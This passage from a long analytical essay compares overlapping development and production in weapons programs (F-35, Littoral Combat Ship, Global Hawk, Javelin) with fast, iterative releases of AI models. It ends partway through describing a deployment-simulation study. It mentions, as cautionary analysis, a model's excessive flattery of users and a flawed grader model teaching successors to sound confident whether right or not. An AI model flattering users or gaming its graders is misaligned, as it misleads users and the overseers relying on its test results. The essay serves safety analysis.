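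The early aircraft, which were the most likely to need repair, were also the most expensive. At GAO's prices, the 125 Air Force jets in the first eight lots cost about $15.3 billion, $5.5 billion more than the same number would have cost at the later price, ignoring inflation. The Pentagon could have bought fewer jets while the design was still changing, although somebody has to buy the expensive early units of any product.

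Overlap also put aircraft into service sooner. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready in 2015, nine years before the Pentagon approved full-rate production. They were of limited use at first. The Pentagon's testers, quoted by POGO, said pilots of that version would have to avoid threats and rely on other friendly forces. Still, crews and mechanics could start learning the aircraft.

According to the official figures, the defenders of overlap were right that repairs would cost little compared with the whole program, even though the design was less mature than they had believed, as the 2011 panel had said. Repair costs may have stayed low partly because the Pentagon postponed so many orders, which left fewer early aircraft to retrofit.

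Repair costs may also miss much of the damage from overlap. GAO has repeatedly named overlap and poor early knowledge as major causes of the program's cost growth and delays. A 2012 revision put the estimated cost $162.7 billion above the 2001 figure and set deliveries back five to six years. Nobody has worked out how much of this came from overlap. The Institute for Defense Analyses (2010), which studied the problem for the Pentagon, attributed a 23 percent increase in the average cost of an aircraft to errors in the original estimate, so optimistic assumptions had hidden much of the growth from the start.

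POGO also objects that once the Pentagon has spent billions on a weapon and created jobs in many places, Congress finds it harder to cancel or restructure the program, whatever the tests show. The formula for repair costs doesn't include this political effect.

### An engine that it was too late to change

Most of the faults described so far could be repaired, for example by strengthening a bulkhead or replacing a fuel tube. But correcting the F-35's cooling problem properly meant changing the engine.

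In 2008 Lockheed discovered that the system that cools the F-35's electronics would need more air pressure from the engine than anyone had planned. In 2013 it asked for a change to the engine's design. Program officials decided it was too late, since engineers had finished designing and verifying the engine and a change would take too much time and money. They kept the engine, knowing it would wear out faster and need more maintenance. GAO reports that the cooling problem has added $38 billion to the program's estimated lifetime cost.

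That is about 27 times the official estimate for retrofits. The larger figure covers decades of operation, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the gap gives some idea of how much more a locked-in choice can cost than a long list of ordinary repairs. The case also shows a limit of the formula, which counts finished units. The design had become too expensive to change because so much other work depended on it, and officials did not give the number of aircraft as their reason for keeping the engine.

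### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Littoral Combat Ship is a clearer case of lock-in. The Navy announced it in 2001 as a small, fast ship for coastal waters. The hull would carry interchangeable sets of equipment for hunting mines, hunting submarines or fighting small boats, and a crew would swap sets in port within a few days. The Navy would be able to add a better sonar without replacing the ship.

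This resembled the successful submarine sonar program, which also separated parts that change quickly from parts that last. The Navy planned to build a few ships of each design, experiment with them and use the results to design the next version. GAO warned in 2005 that the schedule left too little time for this. The Navy was preparing to commit to later ships before it could learn much from the earlier ones.

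The Navy had hired two teams in 2004. Lockheed Martin's team designed a steel ship with a conventional single hull, and General Dynamics' team designed an aluminum ship with three hulls. The Navy expected to try both, then decided in 2009 to choose one. But in late 2010 both teams offered lower prices than the Navy had expected, so it asked Congress for permission to buy ten ships from each, and Congress agreed.

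Keeping both designs got the Navy more ships for its money in the short run and let two shipyards keep their workers. But the Navy then needed two sets of spare parts and two training courses for ships meant to do the same job. It also committed to both designs when only two of the ships were in service and none of the three sets of equipment was ready.

Development of the equipment went badly. The set for fighting small boats depended on a missile that the Army was developing but cancelled in 2010. The mine-hunting set relied on an underwater drone that kept breaking down in tests, and the Navy gave up on the drone in 2016. In 2022 the Navy proposed cancelling the submarine-hunting set. By then it had also abandoned the idea of routinely swapping sets and had begun assigning each ship to a single task.

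The first two ships left service in 2021, after about 11 and 13 years. The Navy had designed them to last 25. It had used them mainly for testing, and their equipment and structure differed so much from those of later ships that officials did not think upgrading them was worth the cost. In 2022 the Navy asked to retire nine more, all of Lockheed's design and some only a few years old. Congress let it retire four, including USS *Sioux City*, which left the fleet in August 2023 after less than five years.

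Two problems lay behind that request, and only the second was a case of lock-in. The first was an expensive but ordinary fault, a defective gear that connected the engines on Lockheed's ships. Engineers found a fix, and the Navy refused to accept new ships until the builder had installed it. The second was the cancellation of the submarine-hunting set, which left the Navy with ships whose intended job had disappeared. It could not convert them to another job without rebuilding them.

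Separating the hull from the equipment did save part of the program. Engineers replaced the failed mine-hunting drone with a different one, and the Navy declared the new set of equipment ready in 2023 and sent ships carrying it to Bahrain in 2025. Replacing the drone would have been much harder if the original had been built into the hull. The Navy also found a different missile for fighting small boats. But replaceable equipment protects a buyer only if some version of it eventually works, and the Navy took a large risk by buying 35 hulls on the assumption that all three sets would.

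The Navy could have been more cautious, building two or three ships of each design and then waiting. The shipyards might have lost workers, and later ships might have cost more. But the Navy would have discovered the failure of the drone and the missile while it could still choose how many ships to buy and of which design.

### Repairing an AI model

AI developers have no production line in this sense, because copying a trained model costs almost nothing. How hard a fault is to correct therefore depends on who controls the copies and has little to do with how many there are.

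A hosted model needs only one correction, as when OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o in April 2025. That correction costs about the same for a thousand users as for a billion, so the repair cost in the formula no longer depends on *N*. The harm done before the repair still does, and it builds up faster than with aircraft, because a company can give a faulty model to all its users on the first day, while an air force receives faulty jets one at a time.

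Flaws in an open-weight model are harder to fix than flaws in the F-35. Most owners of a faulty jet want it repaired, but somebody who downloaded a model because its safeguards are weak will want to keep them weak. The formula doesn't apply to those copies, since no amount of money will repair them.

Developers can respond only by doing more before release. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before releasing the two models, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It concluded that even then the model fell short of OpenAI's "High" threshold. This test was sensible because OpenAI could not reverse the release, but it covered only the dangers that OpenAI thought to test and the training methods that existed then.

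### When users want the old model back

Two days after publishing those weights, OpenAI found out that withdrawing a hosted model can be hard too. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. There was no technical obstacle, but many users were furious. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their work, and promised plenty of notice before retiring any in future.

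Businesses have a more practical reason to resist. A company that builds a product on a model spends months adjusting its instructions to that model's behavior. A replacement may be better on average and still break the product, for example by formatting an invoice differently. OpenAI avoided much of this trouble in August by keeping GPT-4o available to software developers when it removed the model from ChatGPT.

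The protest also affected the next model. About a week after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier because users had found it too formal. It said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Even so, the episode complicates the theory that releases make later models safer. Users missed GPT-4o's warmth, among other things, and excessive warmth had been the fault in the April update. Altman said some people had asked for the old flattering style because nobody in their lives had ever encouraged them. Unlike a cracked bulkhead, a fault in a model may have defenders because users enjoy it.

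On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. On a service as large as ChatGPT, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, but this time the company went ahead with the retirement.

So GPT-4o was not locked in as firmly as the F-35's engine, since the protest only delayed its retirement by six months. The protest is also weak evidence about what would happen in an emergency, because OpenAI was replacing an old product and had not told users that they were in danger. When OpenAI withdrew the April update after only a few days, there was no comparable protest. The difference suggests that a developer should withdraw a model it has doubts about early, before people come to depend on it in their work or emotional lives.

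A dangerous model would be harder to withdraw after years of use. If hospitals and banks depended on it, switching it off could itself cause serious harm. The developer's ability to change the model on its servers in hours would be of limited use, because it would also need a tested replacement and time to move customers across.

### Do fast releases count as concurrency?

When a company releases models as little as a week apart, as happened with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, some of what it learns from one model must come too late for the next. This looks like concurrency. If a fault takes *t* weeks to find and the company releases a model every *s* weeks, roughly *t*/*s* more models may have the same fault. Outsiders were still assessing the harm from GPT-4o's flattery three months after the April update. In those three months, a company releasing a model every two weeks would have put out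 about six more.

The comparison only partly holds for hosted models, though. Concurrency is expensive for the F-35 because somebody has to bring in each aircraft and take it apart. If six hosted models share a fault, the developer may have to correct all six, but not hundreds, and can also withdraw them. The comparison holds much better for open-weight models, because faulty releases accumulate and nobody can recall them.

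The F-35's software offers a closer parallel than its airframe. After 2018 the program tried to issue new software every six months. DOT&E found that this left too little time to test whether changes had broken working functions, and that pilots and mechanics were discovering significant problems in the field. Some of the changes that caused problems were meant to be fixes. Software is easy to replace, but the program still had these problems because each new version arrived before testers understood the last one.

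AI developers face the same risk. They can go back to an older model, but when they have released several within weeks, they may not know which was sound.

### Models that help to build their successors

Developers can also use one model to help build the next, by having it write training examples, grade the newer model's answers, or write some of the code and tests. This fits concurrency better than a fast release schedule does, because a fault in the older model can already be part of the newer one by the time the developer finds it.

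Suppose the email assistant from the earlier example has a flaw that nobody has noticed. It gives high marks to any answer that sounds confident. The company uses it to grade the training answers of its successor, which learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. Thirty weeks later somebody finds the flaw. Correcting the old assistant takes an afternoon, but this does nothing for the successor, whose training is finished. If the company trains a new model every ten weeks and each one grades the next, three later models may have the problem. Assume that retraining each would cost $100 million. The total is then

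3 × $100 million = $300 million.

The arithmetic is the same as for the F-35, and it treats every unit as equally faulty. But models, unlike aircraft, can pass on their faults. Each model in the chain may exaggerate the habit it learned from the last, so that the third is much worse than the first. Human examples or a different grader might instead weaken the habit at each step, and further training might remove it without the developer having to start again. The formula doesn't predict which of these will happen.

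The developer has an important advantage in that the successor is still inside the company when its training ends, so testers can catch the flaw before it reaches users. That protection depends on how independent the tests are. If the old assistant also wrote them, they may reward confident answers too, and the new model would then pass. The F-35 program built hundreds of aircraft while it waited for a simulator good enough to test them, whereas this developer would have its tests on time but they would miss the flaw.

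The company can limit the damage by having people, or a model with a different history, check some of the grading. It can also record which model produced or graded each part of the training data. When somebody finds a flaw in the old assistant, engineers can use that record to work out which later models to examine, instead of having to suspect all of them.

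## What simulation and statistics show about overlapping work

To learn whether overlap usually causes trouble, researchers have to compare many programs, including ones that went well. Auditors and reporters write most about programs that go wrong, such as the F-35 and the Littoral Combat Ship, which make overlap look expensive. The Pershing I missile gets less attention. In the 1960s the Pentagon approved its production more than two years before field testing began, and the missile still met its most important goals without significant delays or cost increases.

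### Four searches for a pattern

In 1977, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed 62 programs dating back to 1940 and concluded that concurrency did not correlate with whether a program met its goals for cost, schedule or performance. The board did not present its detailed data or definitions, so later researchers could not check the result.

Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, tried again for the Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes spending for Congress. The study covered 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the forces. Glass measured concurrency by how much of the initial operational testing remained when the Pentagon approved the first production:

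concurrency = (testing time left at approval ÷ total testing time) × 100

If testing takes twelve months and approval comes after four, concurrency is 8 ÷ 12, or 67 percent. The table gives averages for three groups of programs, with delay shown as a percentage of the time originally planned from the start of full-scale development to the first unit ready for use.

| Concurrency | Programs | Average concurrency | Unit cost as share of plan | Delay |
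|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 79% | 288% | 50% |
| Medium | 5 | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 15% | 193% | 59% |

Average cost rises with concurrency, but individual programs vary widely. The Copperhead guided artillery shell and the CH-47 helicopter both had a concurrency of 67 percent. The shell cost 527 percent of the planned amount and the helicopter 141 percent. Across all 14 programs, the correlation between concurrency and cost growth was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so concurrency explains about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth. With so few programs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong almost one time in five.

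Glass reported a correlation of 0.12 between overlap and delay, which accounts for almost none of the variation in delay. Recalculating it from the individual programs gives −0.12, so programs with more overlap tended to slip slightly less.

The sample also leaves out some of the worst outcomes because it includes only weapons that reached the forces. This excludes failures like the DIVAD air-defense gun. The Army bought 146 of these guns while tests still gave reason to doubt them, and the program ended in August 1985. Glass also could not compare any program with a slower version of itself, because the Pentagon did not prepare an alternative plan without overlap.

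*An Analysis of Weapon System Cost Growth* (Drezner, Jarvaise and colleagues, RAND, 1993) used a much larger database of 197 programs and concentrated on 128 that were at least three years into full development. Adjusted for inflation and changes in the number of weapons ordered, their costs averaged 20 percent more than estimated. That average had barely moved since the mid-1960s, despite repeated reforms.

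The RAND team measured concurrency as the number of months between the approval of first production and the end of initial operational testing. They found no strong link between concurrency and cost growth in either direction. Among the programs with some overlap, more overlap seemed to go with lower cost growth. But when the researchers examined a few programs in detail, they found that some of the official dates were wrong, especially for the end of testing. Random errors like these tend to hide a real relationship, so the null result is weaker evidence than the size of the database suggests.

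Other comparisons in the same database are relevant to buying weapons in steps. The 36 programs that modified an existing weapon overran by 16 percent on average, against 21 percent for 84 new ones, which gives modest support to building on something that already works. Surprisingly, the 52 programs that built prototypes overran by 26 percent, against 16 percent for the 49 that didn't build them. Prototypes probably don't cause overruns. Drezner and colleagues suggested that managers may build them mostly for the hardest weapons. The prototyped programs were also smaller, and small programs tend to have larger percentage overruns.

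The same problem could distort the findings about overlap. If managers start production early mainly when they trust a design, the programs with the most overlap will also be the easiest ones, and overlap will look less risky than it is.

In 2006 the Navy's acquisition office blamed high concurrency for much of the Littoral Combat Ship's cost growth. Birchler, Christle and Groo, of the Center for Naval Analyses, then tested for that office whether high concurrency generally leads to cost growth, and published their results in Defense Acquisition University's *Defense AR Journal* (2011). They measured overlap as the share of research and development funds that fell in the same years as production funds. They ignored the last 5 percent of development funds because minor updates can continue for years. Of 43 mature programs, 28 had data good enough to use.

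The researchers expected moderate overlap to work best, since too little makes a program drag on and too much exposes it to technical risk. A curve fitted to that pattern explained about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth when they used planned overlap, but only 2 percent once they removed one extreme program. It explained none of the variation when they used actual overlap.

The one difference that stood out was that programs with little planned overlap had more cost growth, contrary to the usual warning. Excluding the extreme program, cost growth averaged about 110 percent for programs with planned overlap below 30 percent and about 50 percent for the rest. The researchers seem to have chosen the 30 percent line after looking at the data, which makes the gap weaker evidence. Managers may also have planned less overlap for weapons they expected to be difficult.

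Budgets are a crude measure of overlap too. If engineers are still designing the radio while the factory builds a finished wing, design and production spending overlap, but the radio work may not require any changes to the wing. Budgets also miss a more serious risk that arises when a weapon depends on a radar that a separate program is still developing.

The article in the Defense Acquisition University journal concludes that concurrency by itself does not predict cost growth, and that it probably causes trouble only in particular circumstances, which the article could not identify. Design maturity is an obvious candidate. If early production saves money when the design is sound but wastes it otherwise, a study that mixes the two cases will find little average effect. This would reconcile the weak statistics with the F-35, whose builders started without a solid design.

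### Eleven programs in a hurry

In *Assessment of Accelerated Acquisition of Defense Programs* (2016), Van Atta, Kneece and Lippitz of the Institute for Defense Analyses identified 18 programs that the Pentagon had tried to speed up, out of about 330 major programs since 1975. They studied 11 of the 18 closely to learn what separated the successes from the failures.

Some successful programs used existing products. When roadside bombs were killing troops in Iraq, the Pentagon bought heavily armored trucks called MRAPs, based on proven technology. The Army's Stryker vehicle and the Air Force's MC-12W surveillance aircraft also adapted existing designs. Other programs, such as the Predator, Global Hawk and Reaper drones, began by giving users an immature technology before anyone had written a formal requirement for it. The F-117A stealth aircraft was a rarer case, a secret crash program that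 produced a new aircraft in four years under the Secretary of Defense's direct oversight.

The failed programs also had support from senior leaders. The Army spent more than $10 billion on the Future Combat System before Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled it. Engineers could not meet the deadline leaders had set for that program, or the deadline and cost limit they had set for the Littoral Combat Ship. In the successful programs, leaders were willing to adjust the requirements to fit what was available. This matches the condition in the Pentagon's 2003 rules that a first version should use technology that already works, although the drones show that an experiment can succeed without proven technology.

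These cases can't show how often accelerated programs succeed. "Accelerated" has no agreed definition, so Van Atta and colleagues chose programs using their own judgment and that of other colleagues. They had no matched group of slower programs for comparison. Senior officials also gave many of the fast programs unusual attention, which may have helped as much as the speed did.

Whether a program counts as a success also depends on the measure used. Global Hawk had the worst cost growth of the nine programs that GAO studied closely, but Van Atta's team counted the drone as a success because it filled a serious gap in surveillance during allied operations.

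### What cost figures leave out

Apart from these case studies, the research measures cost and time. It seldom measures harm to people, so it bears on safety only indirectly.

The Patriot missile, one of Glass's 14 programs, shows how large the gap can be. Its unit cost was 256 percent of the plan, and its delay was 24 percent. No one could have predicted from either number the clock error that kept the battery at Dhahran from tracking a Scud three years later. Correcting the error would have added too little to the program's total cost to notice, yet 28 soldiers died before the correction arrived.

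High cost growth can even be a sign of a sounder weapon, because a program that searches hard for faults and repairs them will spend more than one that leaves them alone. Drezner and colleagues compared cost growth with a rough score for how well each weapon met its performance goals and found no relationship. They considered the score too crude to settle the question, but their result does not support the idea that a program on budget has produced a sound weapon.

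The armored trucks are an exception because the concern there was saving lives. According to Van Atta's team, observers believe the trucks saved a substantial number of Americans, although analysts dispute the estimates. Bureaucratic obstacles had delayed the trucks until the Secretary of Defense intervened. This is good evidence that waiting can be dangerous too. But the benefit came from having a proven product sooner, so it doesn't show that early use makes the next product safer.

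A proper study of safety would need to record when each fault entered service, how many people were exposed to it, who found it and how long the repair took. It would then compare programs with more and less overlap. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update gives several of these facts for one fault, including the update's release and withdrawal dates and a rough number of users, but not the number of people harmed.

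### A simulated Javelin

The Pentagon never buys the same weapon twice by different methods, so researchers can also use computer simulations to compare the methods. Dillard and Ford (2007), in *Too Little Too Soon?*, simulated a weapons program based on the Javelin, a portable anti-tank missile that the Army had developed in a single step. They compared building the whole weapon at once with building it in overlapping increments, which they called the spiral case.

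| Measure | Single step | Spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks until the first requirement was met | 470 | 397 |
| Weeks until it met all the requirements it ever would | 518 | 762 |
| Development cost | $719 million | $1,555 million |
| Requirements met by the deadline | 91% | 18% |
| Requirements met in the end | 91% | 91% |

In the spiral case, users get a first version 73 weeks earlier than they would from the single-step program, but they wait another 244 weeks for everything else, and the work costs more than twice as much. For a unit in urgent need, the earlier delivery may be worth it. It is less worthwhile if the first version does little, since the single-step program overtakes it less than a year and a half later.

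Much of this follows from Dillard and Ford's assumptions about overhead. In their model, every increment goes through five phases, from setting requirements to user testing, and each phase includes start-up and review work that adds nothing to the product. Each increment has five major reviews, so a program with three increments has fifteen, compared with five for a single-step program.

In a simplified version of the invented drone example, a team of engineers needs 90 weeks to develop the features and 20 weeks for each round of start-up and review. Building the complete drone in one round takes 110 weeks. If the team divides the features equally among three increments and builds them one after another, each increment takes 30 + 20 = 50 weeks. The patrol gets its first drone after 50 weeks instead of 110, but the last increment arrives after 150.

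The simulation also assumes a fixed total workforce with fixed productivity, so managers can't hire more people when increments overlap. Some work can't start until engineers have finished something else. Checks within each phase also miss some errors, and when engineers find one in a later phase, the work goes back to the people who did it, who must agree on a correction, repeat the work and have it checked again. With several increments in progress, the main bottleneck keeps moving, and managers find it harder to identify. If they do identify it, adding people there can reduce the total cost.

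These are plausible reasons for a program to slow down, but two other assumptions limit what we can conclude from the result about learning from use. One is that the comparison holds the requirements constant. Dillard and Ford attribute the extra time and cost to postponing work that planners already know about and can estimate, which is incremental development despite the name of the case. The simulation doesn't count the benefit of discovering from early users that a requirement, such as the invented drone's six-hour endurance, was unnecessary.

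The model also assumes that users' final testing finds every defect, so no fault can survive testing and then come to light in service. This assumption rules out the main safety argument for early release, which is that use reveals faults that testing missed. The result is therefore evidence about the cost of dividing up known work, but not about whether early users would have found a dangerous fault.

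Matching the model to the Javelin makes its single-step case more believable but gives less support to its multi-step case, since nobody built a Javelin in steps. Dillard and Ford described their results as relative and did not recommend using them to manage a particular program.

The point about overhead still applies to AI developers. Each new model needs its own safety tests and someone to interpret them, so small releases are easier to understand only if staff have time to examine them. If a company with a fixed safety team releases six models in three months instead of one, it has about a sixth as much staff time for each. It can test less, reuse old results or hire more people.

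### Two missiles, two strategies

Dillard and Ford also compared two real missiles. Dillard had helped manage the development of both, so he knew them well but was not a detached observer.

The Army Tactical Missile System, or ATACMS, gave the Army a way to strike targets more than 100 kilometers away. Its first version used mature parts. The guidance system used a gyroscope from the Boeing 727 airliner, the bomblets came from retired missiles, and the Army already had the launcher. Development began in 1986 and finished on budget in 51 months, three more than planned. The Army had begun low-rate production a year before operational testing, so ATACMS was also a successful case of concurrency. The unit that tested ATACMS fired about 32 production missiles in the Gulf War.

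The Army learned in that war that it needed more range. Satellite navigation had meanwhile made the missile more accurate, so it needed fewer bomblets to hit a target. Engineers removed more than 600 of them, and the lighter missile could fly well over 250 kilometers. Nobody had planned this version at the start. It is a rare clear example of spiral development.

The Javelin's managers attempted a bigger technical advance. They wanted a missile that would guide itself to a tank while the soldier who fired it took cover, which required an infrared sensor that manufacturers could not yet make reliably. Weight was also a problem. Full development grew from a planned 36 months and $298 million to 54 months and $420 million. The Javelin eventually worked very well. Of the more than 1,000 that troops had fired in Iraq and Afghanistan by 2007, close to 98 percent worked.

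ATACMS had better results during development, but it differed from the Javelin in both strategy and technology, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A later increment of ATACMS, meant to carry small guided weapons that found tanks by sound and heat, suggests that technology mattered more. Several of its critical technologies were immature, and its cost grew by 88 percent even though the program was divided into steps.

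Even a small change could be dangerous. A modification to the ATACMS rocket motor saved $15 per missile, but in a test the exhaust burned through the nozzle. Neither the government nor the manufacturer had kept good enough records to be sure which missiles had the faulty part, and retrofitting dozens of them was expensive. An AI developer that can't tell which models were trained with a faulty grader would face a similar problem.

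### Which products suit steps

Dillard and Ford suggested several traits that make a product more or less suitable for release in steps. They based these traits on experience and examples, and had not yet found a way to include them in the simulation. The traits are useful for comparing hosted and open-weight models, though Dillard and Ford did not discuss AI.

Dillard and Ford say that software, unlike bridges and skyscrapers, suits development in steps because it is easy to change and costs almost nothing to copy. Both traits favor early release of a hosted model, because its developer controls changes and access. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can change the model, and a faulty version spreads as easily as a corrected one.

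Some requirements are all or nothing. A missile with 80 percent of its planned range is still useful, but it either can or can't be launched safely from inside a building. The Javelin had to meet that requirement, and an early version that didn't would have been of limited value. Dillard and Ford also list network security as an example. Much of what people want from AI, such as clearer writing or fewer arithmetic mistakes, can improve by degrees. Preventing a model from helping somebody make a biological weapon is closer to all or nothing.

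A high success rate can be misleading here. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 percent of attempts to get dangerous instructions, and an attacker can make 200 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 percent.

The developer of a hosted model may notice the attempts and close the account before the attacker succeeds. With an open-weight model, nobody is monitoring the attempts, and the attacker may be able to remove the safeguard. A developer can wait until the next version to make the model's writing clearer, but should meet a requirement like this before the first release.

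Developing a product in steps is less suitable when its failures could harm users. Dillard and Ford thought that drones and cave-exploring robots suited quick experiments because no operator would die if they failed, while crewed spacecraft and medicines called for more caution. The success of the Predator and its successors fits this idea. AI models are harder to classify, since the same chatbot may correct one person's grammar and encourage another's delusions. The developer of a hosted model can restrict the riskiest uses, as OpenAI did with Astra's cybersecurity features, but can't do this reliably once people run the model themselves. The trait also covers only danger to users, so it leaves out harm to others, such as a cyberattack from a model on a hospital whose staff have never used it.

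Keeping several versions in service is expensive when each needs its own spare parts and training. Dillard and Ford considered this less of a problem for munitions that need no maintenance, which may be one reason ATACMS could have so many variants. The developer of a hosted model has to monitor and test every version it keeps, so it has a reason to retire old ones, even if some customers object. A downloaded model needs almost no upkeep, so its owner has less reason to replace it, and a faulty version can remain in use for years.

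The last trait is how far the parts of a product depend on one another. The Navy could improve its submarine sonar every year partly because engineers had separated the processors from the programs. But parts are often less separate than they look. When the Army added armor to its Humvees, the extra weight wore out their suspensions and drivetrains. Training a model can have similar side effects, as with the GPT-4o update, because the model's abilities and safeguards are not separate parts. Filters and limits on what a model may do are easier to separate, and the developer of a hosted model can improve them without retraining it. A developer that publishes weights can supply the same filters, but users can run the model without them.

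## Whether experience with one version predicts the next

The fourth premise behind iterative deployment is that lessons from one version carry over to the next. This is more likely when the versions are similar, which is why Robert Trager thought developers should release models often and change little each time. But it can be hard to tell in advance how similar two versions will be. The Global Hawk drone and the F-35's computer both changed more than their builders expected. OpenAI has measured how well conversations with one model predict the behavior of its successor.

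### A larger Global Hawk

Global Hawk is a surveillance drone that can stay in the air for more than a day. After trials with demonstrators, the Pentagon approved a cautious plan in March 2001, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004). The Air Force would buy 63 aircraft very similar to the demonstrators and fit better sensors as they became ready, without changing the airframe. Some of the demonstrators later flew over Afghanistan and Iraq and performed well.

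A year later the Pentagon replaced this plan. It wanted a single aircraft to carry both cameras and equipment for intercepting signals, and it considered the existing model, the RQ-4A, too small. The Air Force would now buy only seven RQ-4As, along with 44 of a larger model, the RQ-4B.

| | RQ-4A | RQ-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 2,000 pounds | 3,000 pounds |
| Take-off weight | 26,750 pounds | 32,250 pounds |
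| Wingspan | 116.2 feet | 130.9 feet |
| Time at 60,000 feet | 14 hours | 4 hours |

Officials expected the RQ-4B to be so similar to the RQ-4A that experience with the first would speed up work on the second, but the two models had only about 10 percent in common. The RQ-4B kept the same engine but had a new wing, new landing gear and electric brakes, and the factory needed new tools and processes to build it.

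The Air Force did not build a prototype of the RQ-4B. Because the basic design had evolved from the RQ-4A, the Air Force relied on computer models and component tests, such as wind tunnel tests of the new wing. Production began in July 2004. Within a year, engineers had made more than 2,000 authorized changes to 1,400 drawings, and over half were major, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006). The company that built the tail scrapped seven of its first eight main structural parts. The redesign contributed to a $209 million overrun on the development contract.

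The RQ-4A's success was good evidence that commanders would find such a drone useful. The Air Force also took it as evidence that a different airframe would work, so it skipped the step that would have tested that airframe.

GAO called the combat flights a valuable and realistic trial of the drone, but the flights also slowed the testing by taking up staff, ground stations and equipment that the testers needed. By July 2004 the testers had completed only about 10 percent of the flight test points required in the first phase, which was due to be finished by September.

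The RQ-4B's operational tests ran from October 2010 to January 2011. *Global Hawk* (Fox, Kodzwa and colleagues, 2011) reports that Global Hawks had by then flown over 30,000 combat hours and that the smaller RQ-4A was still the only model in regular military service. That experience did not ensure that the larger RQ-4B would be reliable. The Air Force wanted drones over their targets 55 percent of the time during a month of nearly continuous flying, but DOT&E reported that the RQ-4B achieved 27 percent. Its cameras met or exceeded most requirements, but its equipment for intercepting signals did not consistently produce useful intelligence. The Air Force retired the last RQ-4As in 2011.

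Experience with the RQ-4B itself was more useful. The Air Force improved the supply of spare parts and worked on the components that failed most. Several years later, DOT&E found that the Air Force had corrected most of the reliability problems, although no full retest had confirmed this.

The program had other problems besides the redesign. Fox and colleagues studied why the cost of each aircraft kept growing after 2007, when the Pentagon set a new budget and schedule. As causes, they ranked poor performance by the government and its contractors first, unrealistic estimates second, and unexpected technical problems third, but they thought it was essentially impossible to say how much of the growth each one explained.

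The Pentagon defended spiral development to GAO at the time, saying that it was getting new capabilities to troops quickly and that finishing the tests first would delay them by several years. GAO replied that the Air Force could have kept buying the proven RQ-4A while the new sensors matured. That would have met some of the urgent need without the risk of a new airframe, though no single RQ-4A would have carried both kinds of sensor.

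### The Predator's larger successor

The Air Force was also enlarging another drone, the Predator, and handled it differently. The manufacturer built two prototypes of the larger Predator B, now better known as the Reaper. Officials first planned a strategy similar to Global Hawk's, but senior leaders replaced spiral development with an incremental plan and ran the new model as a separate program with its own schedule and reviews. This delayed its first operational use by three years.

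The Predator B and Global Hawk were both much larger than the drones they grew out of, but the Predator B, whose managers treated the larger model as a new aircraft, had less trouble. By January 2006 its estimated cost per aircraft had risen 11 percent in two years, according to GAO. Global Hawk's had risen 73 percent in five years, partly because the Air Force had cut its order. The Predator B looks better in this comparison partly because it was at an earlier stage. Its program also overlapped production with testing, and the Air Force expected to modify about ten of the first 21 aircraft.

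### A new computer for the F-35

The F-35 changed much less on the outside. The program planned a set of upgrades called Block 4 to add new weapons, a better radar and technology to prevent collisions. Many of these upgrades needed more computing power, so Lockheed Martin developed Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3, a $1.9 billion package that includes a faster processor, more memory and new software.

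TR-3 was due in April 2023, according to Defense One (2025). Lockheed began building jets for the new hardware, but neither the hardware nor the software was ready, and the U.S. military refused to accept the jets. Deliveries stopped that July, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025), and Lockheed parked the finished jets at its own facilities.

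GAO describes several causes. The processor's design was immature, so the supplier delivered too few processors, and delivered them late and with defects. New sensors that give the pilot a view in every direction were also behind schedule. The software was unstable on the ground and in the air. Test pilots found that it did not start reliably, and it caused problems with the radar and cockpit displays.

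The program expected that more than 100 jets might end up in storage, which it considered too risky. In July 2024 it began accepting them with "truncated" software that allowed pilots to train but not to fight. Losey (2024) reported in *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects* that General James Hecker, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe, warned that month, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over." By May 2025 the program had accepted 174 of these aircraft and was withholding about $5 million from Lockheed for each.

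Lockheed announced in June 2025 that it had finished a version fit for combat, but no combat-capable jet with TR-3 had reached American forces by the end of September, according to DOT&E findings reported in The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). In June 2026 the newer jets still could not fly in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. Air Force officials partly blamed the newer jets for the previous year's fall in the F-35's readiness. Meanwhile, the Navy had started converting older aircraft, and one of its depots completed its first F-35Bs with TR-3 in June 2026, according to Satam's *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (2026).

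Block 4 has shrunk because of these and other problems. In 2018 the program planned to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026. It now expects to finish a smaller set in 2031 at the earliest, and has put off some others because they need a better engine.

Pilots had flown hundreds of F-35s with the old computer, but no one could tell from that experience whether the new one would start. The radar and displays depended on the processor, so parts of the aircraft that had worked before might fail once it was changed. The Navy's submarine sonar program showed that a new processor doesn't have to be this disruptive. Much of the F-35's delay also came from late parts and an immature design, which would have caused trouble however well the engineers had learned from the older jets.

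### Replaying old conversations

The submarine program tested new sonar software on recordings from earlier voyages. OpenAI researchers have tried something similar with AI models. The most direct test of whether experience carries over is Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study that OpenAI published in July. Its method has five steps:

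1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the old model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
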